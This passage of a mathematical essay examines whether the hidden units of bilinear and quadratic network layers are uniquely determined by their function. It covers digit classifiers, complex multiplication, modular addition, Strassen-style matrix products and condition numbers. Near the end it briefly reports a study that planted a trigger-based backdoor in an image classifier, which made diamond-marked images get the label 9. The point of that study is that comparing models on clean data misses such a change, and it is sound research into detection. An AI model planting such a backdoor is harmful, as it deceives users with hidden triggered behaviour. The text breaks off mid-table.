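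In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues compared each eigenvector with its best match in another model instead of the eigenvector of the same rank. Among models with 300 inputs and 300 hidden units, the top five or so positive eigenvectors for each digit had matches with a similarity of around 0.9. The top eigenvectors of a model of size 30 and one of size 300 had a similarity of only 0.5 to 0.6.

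These values are high compared with the cosine similarity of two random directions in 784 dimensions, which is typically about 0.03 in absolute value, although a fair baseline for smooth, digit-like images would be higher. But a similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, so the eigenvectors are far from identical.

A few eigenvectors are enough for good accuracy. In the earlier paper, keeping only the ten eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value for each digit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This makes 100 squares, so a layer with 100 hidden units could do almost as well as the original with 300. The later paper reports a drop of only 0.01% with a handful of eigenvectors. That may be a fraction (0.01, or 1%) written as a percentage, since the scale of the accompanying plot goes down only to 0.1%.

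Adding Gaussian noise to the images during training made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Test accuracy was 97.6%, 98.1%, 98.1%, 97.8% and 97.2% at five noise levels, from no noise to a norm of 1. An average digit has a norm of about 0.3, so the strongest noise distorts the images heavily. In the earlier paper, noise at every layer raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%.

The effect of noise on the number of important eigenvectors is less clear. The later paper's main text describes a lower-rank spectrum, but the measurements in its appendix show that the number of important eigenvectors rises with more noise and falls with more weight decay.

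Noise also matters for uniqueness, because the theorems assume that the function is known for every input. Many pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are almost always zero, so clean images barely constrain their weights. When a model is trained without noise, its eigenvectors have large weights on some of these pixels. Pearce and colleagues could make such a model misclassify digits by changing only pixels that were active in fewer than 1% of images. Noise varies every pixel, so training with it constrains the function in all directions.

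### Why stable eigenvectors don't imply stable hidden units

The function alone determines the eigenvectors (apart from ties between eigenvalues), so they don't depend on which hidden units compute it. For example, the earlier layer with outputs y₁ = x₁² − x₃² and y₂ = x₂² − x₃² has three possible pairs of hidden units. The eigenvectors for y₁ are the first and third coordinate vectors whichever pair the layer uses, so their similarity between pairs is exactly 1.

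For the digit classifier, the Jacobian argument rules out such exact alternatives for almost all weights. But the five runs don't compute exactly the same function, and their other eigenvectors could differ a lot even though the top ones are similar.

Adding the same quadratic form to all ten scores changes every digit's eigenvectors but not the softmax probabilities, so two models could make identical predictions and have different eigenvectors. Subtracting the average of each p_a's ten entries from each of those entries removes this ambiguity. Weight decay favours the same choice, because the resulting output weights are the smallest that give the same probabilities with the same input vectors.

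### Matching hidden units across seeds

A direct test would train several models from different random seeds and compare their hidden units up to trivial changes. There seems to be no such published test for bilinear layers, but the components needed to run one exist.

*Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) matches units across seeds in ordinary feed-forward networks with up to 1,024 hidden units. It joins each unit's incoming and outgoing weights into one vector and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance between vectors. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) uses the same algorithm to align SwiGLU layers.

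Comparing units by their joined input weight vectors would miss some matches in a bilinear layer. For example, one unit might have w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), and another w′ = (0, 2) and v′ = (3, 0). Both compute a multiple of x₁x₂, but their joined vectors, (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 3, 0), are orthogonal.

Comparing the units' terms in the function tensor avoids this. The cosine similarity of two terms is the cosine similarity of their output vectors times

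[(w·w′)(v·v′) + (w·v′)(v·w′)] / √([|w|²|v|² + (w·v)²] [|w′|²|v′|² + (w′·v′)²])

For the two units above, this fraction is 6/6 = 1. Rescaling and swapping never change the similarity of the terms, as long as rescaling by negative factors includes the output vector so that the signs cancel. For the digit classifier, the comparison should use the input vectors in pixel space and subtract each output vector's average from its entries. The Hungarian algorithm can then pair the 512 units of one model with those of another. Units with very small terms should count for less, since they hardly affect the scores.

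The test needs a baseline, because the best of 512 candidates will be somewhat similar by chance. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) matches neurons by their activations and repeats the procedure after shuffling the inputs of one model, which leaves only about 20 to 100 matches. For weights, one could shuffle the v_a among the units of one model, which keeps every individual vector but changes which vectors are multiplied together.

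It also needs a measure of how similar the functions are, since models that compute different things can be expected to have different units. The tensor similarity of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues is suitable because it ignores how a layer divides a computation among its units. Their experiments compare checkpoints from training rather than the hidden units of different seeds. If two classifiers had a tensor similarity near 1 but few matching units, the seed would have a large effect on the units but little on the function. As a control, one could train a second layer to copy the first layer's scores on noise as well as images, and check whether the units match once the functions agree closely.

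The result can be partial. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found that 91.8% of the directions learned by sparse autoencoders matched across seeds with a dictionary of 512, 87.0% with one of 4,096 and 54.5% with one of 32,768.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses matching to test whether two language models were trained independently. Each hidden unit in a gated layer has two projections, so if one model derives from the other, matching units by either projection should give the same pairing. Agreement between the pairings is therefore evidence against independence. This works only if independently trained models don't learn the same hidden units, and the test across seeds would measure whether they do in bilinear layers.

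## Layers that compute matrix products, complex products or modular addition

Functions with algebraic structure are often among the exceptions that generic theorems allow, and training can push the weights towards exactly such a function.

Uniqueness usually fails because of symmetry. Suppose we can change the inputs, undo the effect at the outputs, and get the same function. Making these changes to every hidden unit gives another layer that computes the function. If the units are identified, the new ones must be the old ones, reordered, rescaled or swapped. A small change can't turn one unit into another, so a symmetry that varies continuously would have to leave every unit unchanged up to scale. The functions below have continuous symmetries that change the units by more than scale, so their units aren't identified.

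### Complex multiplication

The product of a + ib and c + id has real part y₁ = ac − bd and imaginary part y₂ = ad + bc. If a layer could have complex weights, it would need only two hidden units:

(a + ib)(c + id) = y₁ + iy₂

(a − ib)(c − id) = y₁ − iy₂

No other pair of units works. Each unit must be a combination αy₁ + βy₂, whose 4 × 4 matrix has determinant (α² + β²)²/16. A product of two projections has rank at most two, so this determinant must be zero. Then β = ±iα, which gives the two products above.

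For real α and β, the determinant is zero only if both are zero, so no two real units compute complex multiplication. Three real units are enough, and here are two ways to choose them:

| | Hidden units | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | s = ac, t = bd, u = (a + b)(c + d) | s − t | u − s − t |
| Layer B | s = c(a + b), t = a(d − c), u = b(c + d) | s − u | s + t |

For (1 + 2i)(3 + 4i), the units of layer A compute 3, 8 and 21, and those of layer B compute 9, 1 and 14. Both layers output −5 + 10i.

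There are infinitely many others. For each output, the coefficients of ac, ad, bc and bd form a 2 × 2 matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) for y₁ and rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) for y₂. Both matrices are symmetric, and so is the matrix of the unit (ga + hb)(gc + hd) for any direction (g, h). Symmetric 2 × 2 matrices form a three-dimensional space, and any three directions give a basis of it as long as no two are parallel, so three units with such directions can compute both outputs. Layer A uses (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

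The symmetry of the function adds one more free parameter. Multiplying a + ib by e^(iθ) and c + id by e^(−iθ) leaves the product unchanged, so we can rotate the weights on (a, b) by any angle and those on (c, d) by the opposite angle. With this angle, the family has four parameters. Layer B uses three directions of the kind above and a rotation of 22.5°.

Functions close to complex multiplication also need three real units, because the solutions for β/α remain complex if we slightly change the coefficients with which a and b multiply c and d. Comon and colleagues note that real tensors that need more real terms than complex terms can fill open sets.

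Large layers can also have this freedom. By the general bound for product units, almost all layers with 512 inputs and 256 outputs are identified up to 25,027 hidden units. A layer of this size that uses 384 hidden units to multiply 128 separate pairs of complex numbers is an exception, because each multiplication has its own four-parameter family of alternatives.

### Modular addition

Addition modulo a prime p is a popular task for studying grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training examples. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023), the numbers to be added, a and b, are encoded as two vectors of length p. The vector x has a 1 in position a and zeros elsewhere, and z has a 1 in position b and zeros elsewhere. The network has p outputs, one for each possible sum, and the target is 1 − 1/p for the correct sum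 and −1/p for the rest.

Apart from the 1/p, a bilinear layer can produce these targets by computing

y_c = Σ x_j z_k

where the sum runs over all j and k with j + k = c modulo p. This function is called the cyclic convolution of x and z. For p = 3, four hidden units can compute it:

- S = (x₀ + x₁ + x₂)(z₀ + z₁ + z₂)
- K = (x₀ − x₁)(z₀ − z₁)
- L = (x₁ − x₂)(z₁ − z₂)
- M = (x₀ − x₂)(z₀ − z₂)

The outputs are y₀ = (S + K + M − 2L)/3, y₁ = (S + L + M − 2K)/3 and y₂ = (S + K + L − 2M)/3. To add 1 and 2, the layer takes x₁ = z₂ = 1 and zero for every other input entry. Then S = 1, L = −1 and K = M = 0, so y₀ = 1 and the other outputs are 0.

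The units K, L and M together carry out one complex multiplication. To see why, take the discrete Fourier transform, which replaces x by the p numbers

X_f = Σ x_j e^(2πifj/p)

for the frequencies f = 0, …, p − 1. It turns convolution into ordinary multiplication, so Y_f = X_f Z_f at each frequency. At frequency 0 the numbers are real, and the unit S does the multiplication. The other frequencies come in pairs, f and p − f, whose values are complex conjugates when x and z are real, so one multiplication serves both. For an odd prime p, cyclic convolution therefore splits into one real multiplication and (p − 1)/2 complex ones.

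With three real units for each of the 48 complex multiplications and one for the real multiplication, this takes 145 units for p = 97. Each complex multiplication has its own four-parameter family of decompositions, which gives 192 free parameters in total. Subtracting 1/p from the targets removes only the real multiplication, because the entries of x sum to 1, as do those of z, so frequency 0 always contributes exactly 1/p.

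In terms of waves, part of this freedom is a choice of phases. Let θ = 2πf/p for some nonzero frequency f, and take three hidden units of the form

cos(θa + φ) cos(θb + ψ)

with output weight cos(θc + φ + ψ) to the score for c. Let φ be α, α + 60° and α + 120° in the three units, and let ψ be β, β + 60° and β + 120°. The unwanted terms cancel and the total score for c is

¾ cos(θ(a + b − c))

for every α and β. Weight decay doesn't settle the phases either, because changing α or β rotates the units' vectors without changing their lengths.

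### What a network trained on modular addition has to compute

Those three units are enough to solve the task. Since p is prime and f isn't zero, the score is highest exactly when c is the sum of a and b modulo p. For p = 97, though, the second-highest score is 99.8% of the highest. Using more frequencies can widen this gap.

A network that only has to rank the right answer first doesn't need to compute the whole convolution. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats modular addition this way, as classification with a softmax and cross-entropy loss. Two networks can then give perfect answers while using different frequencies. Their scores differ, so they compute different functions, and this isn't a failure of identification. But knowing the task tells us little about which function a network has learned.

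Trained networks differ in this respect. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) showed that networks with quadratic activations can grok under full-batch gradient descent without explicit regularisation, and gave a solution in which each hidden unit has a single frequency. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), every frequency appears in that solution, while a study of one-layer transformers found only three to eight.

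A layer of squares needs more units than a layer of products. Each unit computes (cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + ψ))², which contains the product we want and the square of each cosine. Many units with different phases can average these squares away. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes that Gromov's explicit weights for the quadratic network work in the limit of infinite width. For ReLU units, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that randomly chosen phases give the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the width grows. The phases can evidently vary a great deal without harming accuracy.

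Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Why Do You Grok?* that quadratic networks which fit the training data with bounded weights generalise well, even from relatively few examples, and that gradient descent with light regularisation can find such networks. This explains why different runs may give the same answers, but it doesn't imply that they compute the same scores, let alone have the same hidden units.

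Nema and colleagues trained bilinear layers on addition modulo 97, using 90% of the 9,409 possible pairs and stopping early if validation accuracy reached 99.9%. Each number had an embedding of length 32, and the layer had 64 hidden units. A model of this size can't compute the exact convolution, because the 97 × 97 matrix for each output would need rank 97 and the 32-dimensional embeddings limit it to 32. The embeddings have room for the cosines and sines of 16 frequencies, which would need 48 of the 64 hidden units.

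To measure how many frequencies such a layer uses, Nema and colleagues take a two-dimensional Fourier transform of each output's matrix and compute the entropy of its power spectrum. Exact addition spreads the power evenly over 97 pairs of frequencies, which gives an entropy of log 97, or about 4.6. A layer with five equally strong frequencies would have an entropy of log 10, or about 2.3. The entropy doesn't depend on the choice of hidden units, so it is meaningful even when the units aren't identified.

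The data also limit how much of the function tensor can be determined. A layer that reads x and z directly has 194 inputs, and each output has 18,915 independent entries in the tensor. Even exact outputs for all 9,409 input pairs leave more than half of these entries undetermined. For instance, the coefficient of x₀x₁ never affects the output, because at least one of these two inputs is always zero.

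### Multiplying 2 × 2 matrices

A layer that multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices A and B has eight inputs and four outputs. The textbook method needs eight hidden units, one for each product of an entry of A with an entry of B. In 1969 Strassen published a method with seven. The table lists Strassen's products next to seven others that work equally well:

| | Strassen | After a change of basis |
|---|---|---|
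| m₁ | (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | (a₁₁ − a₂₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₁ + b₂₂) |
| m₂ | (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | a₂₂(b₁₁ + b₂₁) |
| m₃ | a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | a₁₁b₁₂ |
| m₄ | a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | (a₂₁ − a₂₂)b₁₁ |
| m₅ | (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | a₁₂b₂₂ |
| m₆ | (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂ + b₂₁ + b₂₂) |
| m₇ | (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | (a₁₂ − a₁₁ + a₂₁ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) |

In both columns, the entries of the product C = AB are

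c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇

c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅

c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄

c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

The second column comes from the identity AB = (AQ⁻¹)(QB), which holds for any invertible matrix Q. Applying Strassen's method to AQ⁻¹ and QB also gives AB, but through different units. The table uses the Q with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). If we replace the upper right 1 with a number t, then m₃ becomes a₁₁(b₁₂ + (t − 1)b₂₂). As t goes from 0 to 1, the units change smoothly from those in the first column to those in the second.

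We can replace A by PAQ⁻¹ and B by QBR⁻¹, apply Strassen's method to get P(AB)R⁻¹, and then undo P and R to recover AB. De Groote proved in 1978 that these changes, together with a few discrete symmetries, relate all seven-term schemes to one another. For this reason, *Strassen's 2x2 matrix multiplication algorithm* (2017) calls the algorithm unique up to these transformations.

That uniqueness is much weaker than identification. Chiantini, Ikenmeyer and colleagues (2016) point out in *The geometry of rank decompositions of matrix multiplication I* that such algorithms come in families because of continuous symmetries. Each of P, Q and R has four entries, and multiplying the whole matrix by a number only rescales the units, so nine parameters remain. De Groote's theorem describes all the alternatives, but the function gives no reason to prefer any of them. Weight decay would favour some,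 since most choices of P, Q and R change the lengths of the weight vectors. But rotations preserve these lengths, so at least three free angles would remain.

Kruskal's theorem guarantees that the weight tensor of a seven-unit layer has a unique decomposition if the layer's k-ranks add up to at least 16. A random layer with eight inputs and four outputs has 4 + 7 + 7 = 18. Strassen's layer has at most 12, because its w_a use only the four entries of A and its v_a only the four entries of B. Its weights have no simpler warning sign, such as two units with parallel vectors.

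### Multiplying 3 × 3 matrices

For 3 × 3 matrices, symmetry no longer relates all the schemes. In 1976 Laderman found one with 23 products. According to Perminov (2026), in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices*, the minimum number of products over the real numbers is between 21 and 23. Tomar (2026), in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*, proved that the minimum is 23 in arithmetic modulo 2. The minimum for integer weights is therefore also 23, because reducing an integer scheme modulo 2 gives a scheme that works modulo 2.

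Perminov published 62,029 schemes with 23 products and showed that no symmetry turns one into another. To prove this, Perminov treats the three vectors of each unit as 3 × 3 matrices and lists their ranks. Laderman's scheme, for example, has 13 units in which all three matrices have rank one, four in which all have rank two, and six in which one has rank three and the others rank one. Symmetries can change this pattern only by exchanging the roles of the three matrices, and every scheme in the collection has a different pattern.

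Heule and colleagues had earlier found 17,376 inequivalent schemes, which share only 387 patterns. Combining the two collections gives at least 78,634 inequivalent schemes. The true number is probably larger, because Perminov kept only one scheme for each pattern. Changes of basis like those in the 2 × 2 case also generate a continuous family from each scheme.

More than half of Perminov's schemes came from a method that combines gradient descent with least squares to minimise the error of a 23-term approximation to the tensor. This differs somewhat from training a layer, because the method works on the tensor directly and pushes the weights towards a few simple values. Still, it suggests that a layer trained to multiply 3 × 3 matrices could end up with very different hidden units depending on its initial weights.

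A layer that multiplies two 3×3 matrices has 18 inputs and nine outputs. The theorem of Chiantini and Ottaviani guarantees a unique decomposition for almost all weight tensors of this size with up to 32 terms. Matrix multiplication is an exception, because its 23-term decomposition is not unique.

These counts assume that W takes only A as input and V takes only B. If both projections can take both matrices as input, a layer can also use products such as (a₁₁ + b₂₁)(a₁₂ + b₁₁). These extra products can only add to the alternatives, and they may reduce the number of units needed.

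### Spare, dead and duplicate units

A layer that multiplies 2 × 2 matrices the textbook way has eight hidden units. All of them contribute to the output, and no two compute the same product. But seven units would be enough, and this alone rules out identification.

The general statement is Lemma 30 of *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*. If a network computes a function, then a network with one more hidden unit can compute it in infinitely many ways. The proof adds a unit whose input weights are all zero. This unit always computes zero, so its output vector can be anything.

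One might object that the output vector of a dead unit is an ambiguity nobody cares about. But, as with the digit classifier, a spare unit can also take over part of a live unit's work. The share is arbitrary, since for any vector s,

(w·x)(v·x) = (s·x)(v·x) + ((w − s)·x)(v·x)

A layer with four units could compute complex multiplication using ac, bd, ad and bc, or using the three units of layer A or B with one of them split in this way. The function therefore doesn't imply an interpretation in terms of the four textbook products, though that interpretation may look natural.

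Spare width can be impossible to spot from the weights, because it depends on whether a smaller, entirely different set of units could compute the same product. Nobody knows whether a 23-unit layer for 3 × 3 matrices has a spare unit, even if W acts only on A and V only on B.

Dead and duplicate units are easier to recognise. A unit is dead if any of its three vectors is zero. If only the output vector is zero, the unit may still respond strongly to a recognisable input pattern, so someone studying its activations could mistake it for a working part of the layer. Two units are duplicates if they compute the same product up to scale, which makes one of them redundant.

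Weight decay discourages duplicate units. A unit's smallest possible sum of squared weights is proportional to the ⅔ power of its term's size, so splitting a unit into two equal copies multiplies the sum by 2^(1/3), an increase of about 26%. Without weight decay, the loss does not favour merging the copies.

Spare units also connect solutions that are otherwise far apart. Perminov's search moves between schemes by exchanging parts of two units that share a vector, and gets stuck when no two units share one. It then adds a 24th unit, which creates new shared vectors, and later merges units until 23 remain. A layer with spare width could in principle drift between inequivalent schemes in a similar way without changing its function.

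### Checking a particular set of weights

*Effective criteria for specific identifiability of tensors and forms* (Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven, 2016) describes a deliberately naive test, under which a tensor counts as identifiable if its decomposition has fewer terms than the generic limit. The test is right with probability one for random tensors, but it fails for a⊗a⊗a + b⊗b⊗a, which as a layer consists of two squares with the same output vector. Citing a generic theorem for a trained layer amounts to using this test, which would also give the wrong answer for 3 × 3 matrix multiplication.

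They argue that a test for given weights is worth having only if it never wrongly certifies uniqueness and succeeds for almost all weights in its range. They call such a test effective, and prove that Kruskal's condition is effective wherever it can apply. *Effective identifiability criteria for tensors and polynomials* (2017) gives similar criteria for tensors that are symmetric in some of their indices, like those for layers of squares. No such test can certify Strassen's units, not even Lovitz and Petrov's condition, because those units aren't unique.

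For wide layers, it is often easier to prove that the units are not identified. Usevich and colleagues show that in a network with a unique representation, the functions that a layer's hidden units compute must be linearly independent, and the same holds for products. With 2,048 hidden units, checking linear independence means finding the rank of a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix of inner products between the units' symmetric matrices S_a. The units are also not identified if two of them have parallel output vectors or share an input vector up to scale, which can be checked quickly by comparing all pairs.

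Strassen's layer and layer A pass all these checks, but the test with tangent directions proposed for transformer layers detects both. Layer A has at least ten zero eigenvalues instead of the six that rescaling produces, and Strassen's layer has at least 23 instead of 14. In a trained layer, rounding and incomplete training would make the extra eigenvalues small rather than exactly zero, so whoever runs the test would have to choose a threshold for counting them as zero.

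## Two layers that compute almost the same function

The uniqueness theorems apply to layers that compute exactly the same function. Two training runs never produce exactly the same function, and a layer trained to copy another never matches it exactly. For such pairs, we would like nearly equal functions to imply nearly equal hidden units, but this can fail even when exactly equal functions imply exactly equal units.

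Take two orthogonal input directions a and b of length one, and a layer of squares with two units:

- (a·x)², with output vector (1, 0)
- (b·x)², with output vector (1, ε)

The layer computes y₁ = (a·x)² + (b·x)² and y₂ = ε(b·x)², where ε is a small positive number. Its output vectors aren't parallel, and a and b are linearly independent, so the function determines the units among layers whose units all compute squares, however small ε is.

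Now rotate a and b together by 45 degrees, to a′ = (a + b)/√2 and b′ = (b − a)/√2, and keep the output vectors. The first output doesn't change, because a rotation preserves the sum of the two squares. The second becomes ε(b′·x)². In the coordinates given by a and b, its slice changes by ε times the matrix

```
  1/2  -1/2
 -1/2  -1/2
```

The norm of this matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 1, so the change in the function tensor has norm ε. The tensor has a norm of about 1.41. With ε = 0.01, the two layers differ by 0.7%, yet each new unit is about equally similar to both of the old ones.

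Products have the same problem. Suppose w₁, v₁, w₂ and v₂ are orthogonal and of length one, and the two units have the output vectors above. The eigenvalue method for products shows that this layer is identified. But replacing v₁ with v₁ + w₂ and v₂ with v₂ − w₁ barely changes the function. This exchange preserves the function when there is one output, and here it only adds −ε(w₁·x)(w₂·x) to the second output, which changes the function tensor by about 0.7ε.

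The eigenvalue method separates the units by the ratios of their output weights. These ratios are the eigenvalues, and in both examples they are 0 and ε. Because they are nearly equal, a tiny change to the matrix can turn the eigenvectors by a large angle.

The outputs barely reveal the difference. For inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution, a formula of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues gives the mean squared difference between the outputs of two bilinear layers as

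2‖D‖² + |t|²

where D is the difference between their function tensors and t lists the traces of its slices (the sums of their diagonal entries). In the rotation example the traces are zero, so the result is 2ε², while the mean squared output is about 8. At ε = 0.01, a layer trained to copy the first one could have its units rotated by 45 degrees and still have an error of only 0.0025% of the mean squared output. Even at ε = 0.1, the tensor similarity of the two layers is about 0.999. If two classifiers from different seeds have a similarity that high and few matching units, the reason may be that their units are unstable.

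### A robust version of Kruskal's theorem

Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan (2013), in *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability*, prove a version of Kruskal's theorem that tolerates small errors. They wanted to recover the parameters of statistical models, such as hidden Markov models, from tensors of finite-sample averages, which are never exact.

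Their version replaces the k-rank, which treats nearly parallel vectors as independent, with a robust k-rank. For a chosen number τ, the robust k-rank of a matrix is the largest k such that every set of k columns has a smallest singular value of at least 1/τ. The smallest singular value of a set of columns is the length of their shortest linear combination whose squared coefficients sum to 1. It is zero for dependent columns and small for nearly dependent ones. For (1, 0) and (1, ε) it is about 0.7ε, so these vectors have k-rank two but robust k-rank two only if τ is at least about 1.4/ε.

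Suppose the vectors of a layer with r units have bounded lengths, and the three robust k-ranks add up to at least 2r + 2. The theorem covers any other set of r units with bounded lengths whose weight tensor is within δ of the first. After reordering and rescaling, its vectors are within δ′ of the original ones, provided that

δ ≤ δ′ / (r⁶ × a polynomial in the values of τ, the length bounds and the dimensions)

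The second layer doesn't have to meet any condition on its k-ranks. It can also have fewer units than the first, since units with zero weights can make up the difference.

The hard part was getting a polynomial bound. In an approximate version of Kruskal's permutation lemma, each step down from hyperplanes to lines multiplies the error by roughly τn. Taking k steps therefore requires an initial error below roughly 1/(τn)^k, and k is typically proportional to n. Bhaskara and colleagues found a different induction that doesn't lose accuracy at each step.

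Even the polynomial bound is far too strict to use for a large layer. With 768 inputs, 768 outputs and 1,151 hidden units, the factor r⁶ alone is about 2 × 10¹⁸. To guarantee that the vectors agree to within 0.1, the bound would require the weight tensors to agree to within 4 × 10⁻²⁰, well below double-precision rounding error. A particular layer may be much more stable than this worst-case bound suggests.

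The robust theorem has the same limits as Kruskal's. It applies to the function that a layer of squares computes, but for a layer of products it covers only the weight tensor. Transformer layers are too wide for either theorem.

### The condition number

To find out how stable one particular layer is, we can compute its condition number. Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2016), in *The condition number of join decompositions*, define it for a large class of decompositions. The condition number κ is the largest possible ratio between the change in the terms and the change in the tensor, for very small changes after which the tensor is still a sum of r terms. For small errors this gives the rule of thumb

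change in the terms ≲ κ × change in the tensor

where the change in the terms is the square root of the sum of their squared changes.

They prove that κ is 1 divided by the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the vectors in an orthonormal basis of each unit's tangent space. κ is 1, its lowest possible value, if the tangent spaces are orthogonal to each other, and infinite if a continuous family of alternative decompositions passes through the weights.

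In the rotation example, all but one pair of these columns are orthogonal. Both tangent spaces contain a direction that mixes a with b, the first with the output vector (1, 0) and the second with (1, ε). If θ is the angle between the two output vectors, the smallest singular value is √(1 − cos θ), so

κ = 1/√(1 − cos θ) ≈ √2/θ

which is about 141 for ε = 0.01. This agrees with the rotation by 45 degrees, which changed the tensor by ε and each of the two terms by about 1, or √2 in total.

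Any two hidden units have such a pair of tangent directions, whatever their input vectors are. So κ is at least 1/√(1 − cos θ) for every layer, where θ is the smallest angle between the lines through two output vectors. This bound is easy to compute. The eigenvalue method shows that almost all layers with 1,024 inputs, two outputs and 512 product units are identified. But among 512 random directions in a plane, the closest two are typically only about 0.0007 degrees apart, which makes κ at least 100,000 or so. With ten outputs, the closest two are typically about 18 degrees apart, and the lower bound is only 4.5.

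Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2018), in *On the average condition number of tensor rank decompositions*, prove that the average of κ over random Gaussian vectors is infinite if one dimension of the tensor is two. They give strong evidence that it is finite when all three dimensions are at least three. The lower bound for a pair of units makes this plausible. Two random directions in a plane are equally likely to form any angle, so the average of 1/θ is infinite. In three dimensions, the probability density of small angles is proportional to θ, so the average is finite. An infinite average can come from rare extreme cases, so the typical condition number need not be large.

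The answer changes if one draws the tensor itself at random from all tensors of rank r, instead of drawing the vectors. Beltrán, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2019), in *The average condition number of most tensor rank decomposition problems is infinite*, show that the average condition number is then infinite for most sizes and ranks. If only the directions of the terms matter and not their sizes, the average is finite for rank two, and their experiments suggest the same for much higher ranks. This is encouraging for interpretability, where a unit's direction usually matters more than its size.

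They also warn that tensors built from random vectors are heavily biased towards being well-conditioned, so an algorithm that works on them may do worse on realistic ones. For the same reason, a method for matching hidden units across seeds should not be tested only on layers with random weights. Trained weights don't follow either distribution, so the averages can't replace computing κ for each layer.

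The tangent-direction test proposed for transformer layers can provide κ if we first replace each unit's tangent directions with an orthonormal basis. Then κ = 1/√λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products. The original test left open how small an eigenvalue has to be to count as zero, but with κ we don't need to decide that in advance. If two function tensors differ by δ, we can expect their terms to agree only to within about κδ. Since κ doesn't depend on the sizes of the terms, a unit whose term is smaller than κδ could turn into a completely different unit.

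A single nearly parallel pair makes κ large, even if thousands of other units are stable. The eigenvectors for the smallest eigenvalues are therefore also worth examining, because they show which units' changes can offset each other. For a layer of products, the formula requires that no unit be an exact square, because the set of products isn't smooth at squares. Like the original test, κ gives no information about isolated alternatives far from the given weights.

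### Approaching a function with too few units

A layer can also come arbitrarily close to a function that it has too few units to compute. Consider

y₁ = 2x₁x₂

y₂ = x₁²

A layer of squares can compute this with three units, x₁², x₂² and (x₁ + x₂)², but not with two. The matrix of y₂ − t y₁ has determinant −t². With two squares, the determinant would be a constant times (p₂₁ − t p₁₁)(p₂₂ − t p₁₂), where p_ka is again the weight from unit a to output k. This equals −t² for all t only if both weights to the second output are zero, which would make y₂ zero.

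The two-unit layer from the section on Kruskal's theorem, with units (x₁ + εx₂)² and x₁² and output vectors (1/ε, 1) and (−1/ε, 0), still gets as close as we like to the function (2x₁x₂, x₁²) as ε shrinks toward 0. For ε = 0.01 and x = (1, 2), its outputs are 4.04 and 1.0404 instead of 4 and 1.

The border rank of a tensor is the smallest number of terms that can approximate it with arbitrarily small error. Here the rank is three and the border rank is two. de Silva and Lim, in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*, prove that this is essentially the only way for two terms to approach a three-index tensor of higher rank. The limit always has rank exactly three and the form

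x₁ ⊗ x₂ ⊗ y₃ + x₁ ⊗ y₂ ⊗ x₃ + y₁ ⊗ x₂ ⊗ x₃

In this formula, x_i and y_i are linearly independent vectors for each i. Setting every x_i to (1, 0) and every y_i to (0, 1) gives the example above.

They also show that the tensors without a best approximation by two terms form a set of positive volume. If a wider layer's weight tensor were in this set and we fitted two units to it, no weights would be optimal, because larger weights that cancelled each other more precisely could always reduce the error further. Weight decay would stop the growth, but the resulting units would depend on its strength.

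A large condition number κ is a warning sign. Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven prove that κ and at least two of the terms grow without limit along any such sequence. Their proof covers ordinary tensors and layers of squares, but they don't know whether a similar result holds for block terms, the class that includes products. In the example, κ is about 2.8/ε³, or nearly three million for ε = 0.01. At that ε, two units with output weights of 100 and −100 respond to almost the same thing, although the layer's function has no coefficient larger than about 2.

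For weight tensors that satisfy Kruskal's condition, the theorem of Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz rules this out.

### Inputs that don't cover the whole space

So far, two functions have counted as close only if they are close for all inputs, but training compares them only on data. If the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace, adding a vector orthogonal to it to any w_a or v_a doesn't change the layer's outputs on the data. The data then determine only k(k + 1)/2 numbers per output instead of n(n + 1)/2, and they determine at most the projections of the w_a and v_a onto the subspace.

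The uniqueness theorems still apply to these projections, with k in place of n. For a layer of products with 768 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, counting parameters rules out uniqueness if the data span 68 dimensions or fewer. If they span 85 or more, the general bound for products guarantees uniqueness for almost all weights. So the projected units could be identifiable even if the data leave almost nine tenths of the 768 input dimensions unused.

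Data tend to vary a little in every direction but a lot in only some. If two input coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the rest have 1, the product of those two is typically a hundredth as large as the product of two others. Two layers can then have very different coefficients for the smaller product and still give almost the same outputs on the data.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues show how much comparing models on data can miss. They trained a bilinear classifier on photographs of house numbers, then planted a backdoor in a second phase of training, in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in one corner and the label 9. The attack succeeded on 96% of images with the diamond, while test accuracy on clean images was still 81%.

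They then compared checkpoints from before and after the change, using the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between groups. A larger gap means that the measure separates the groups more clearly:

| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
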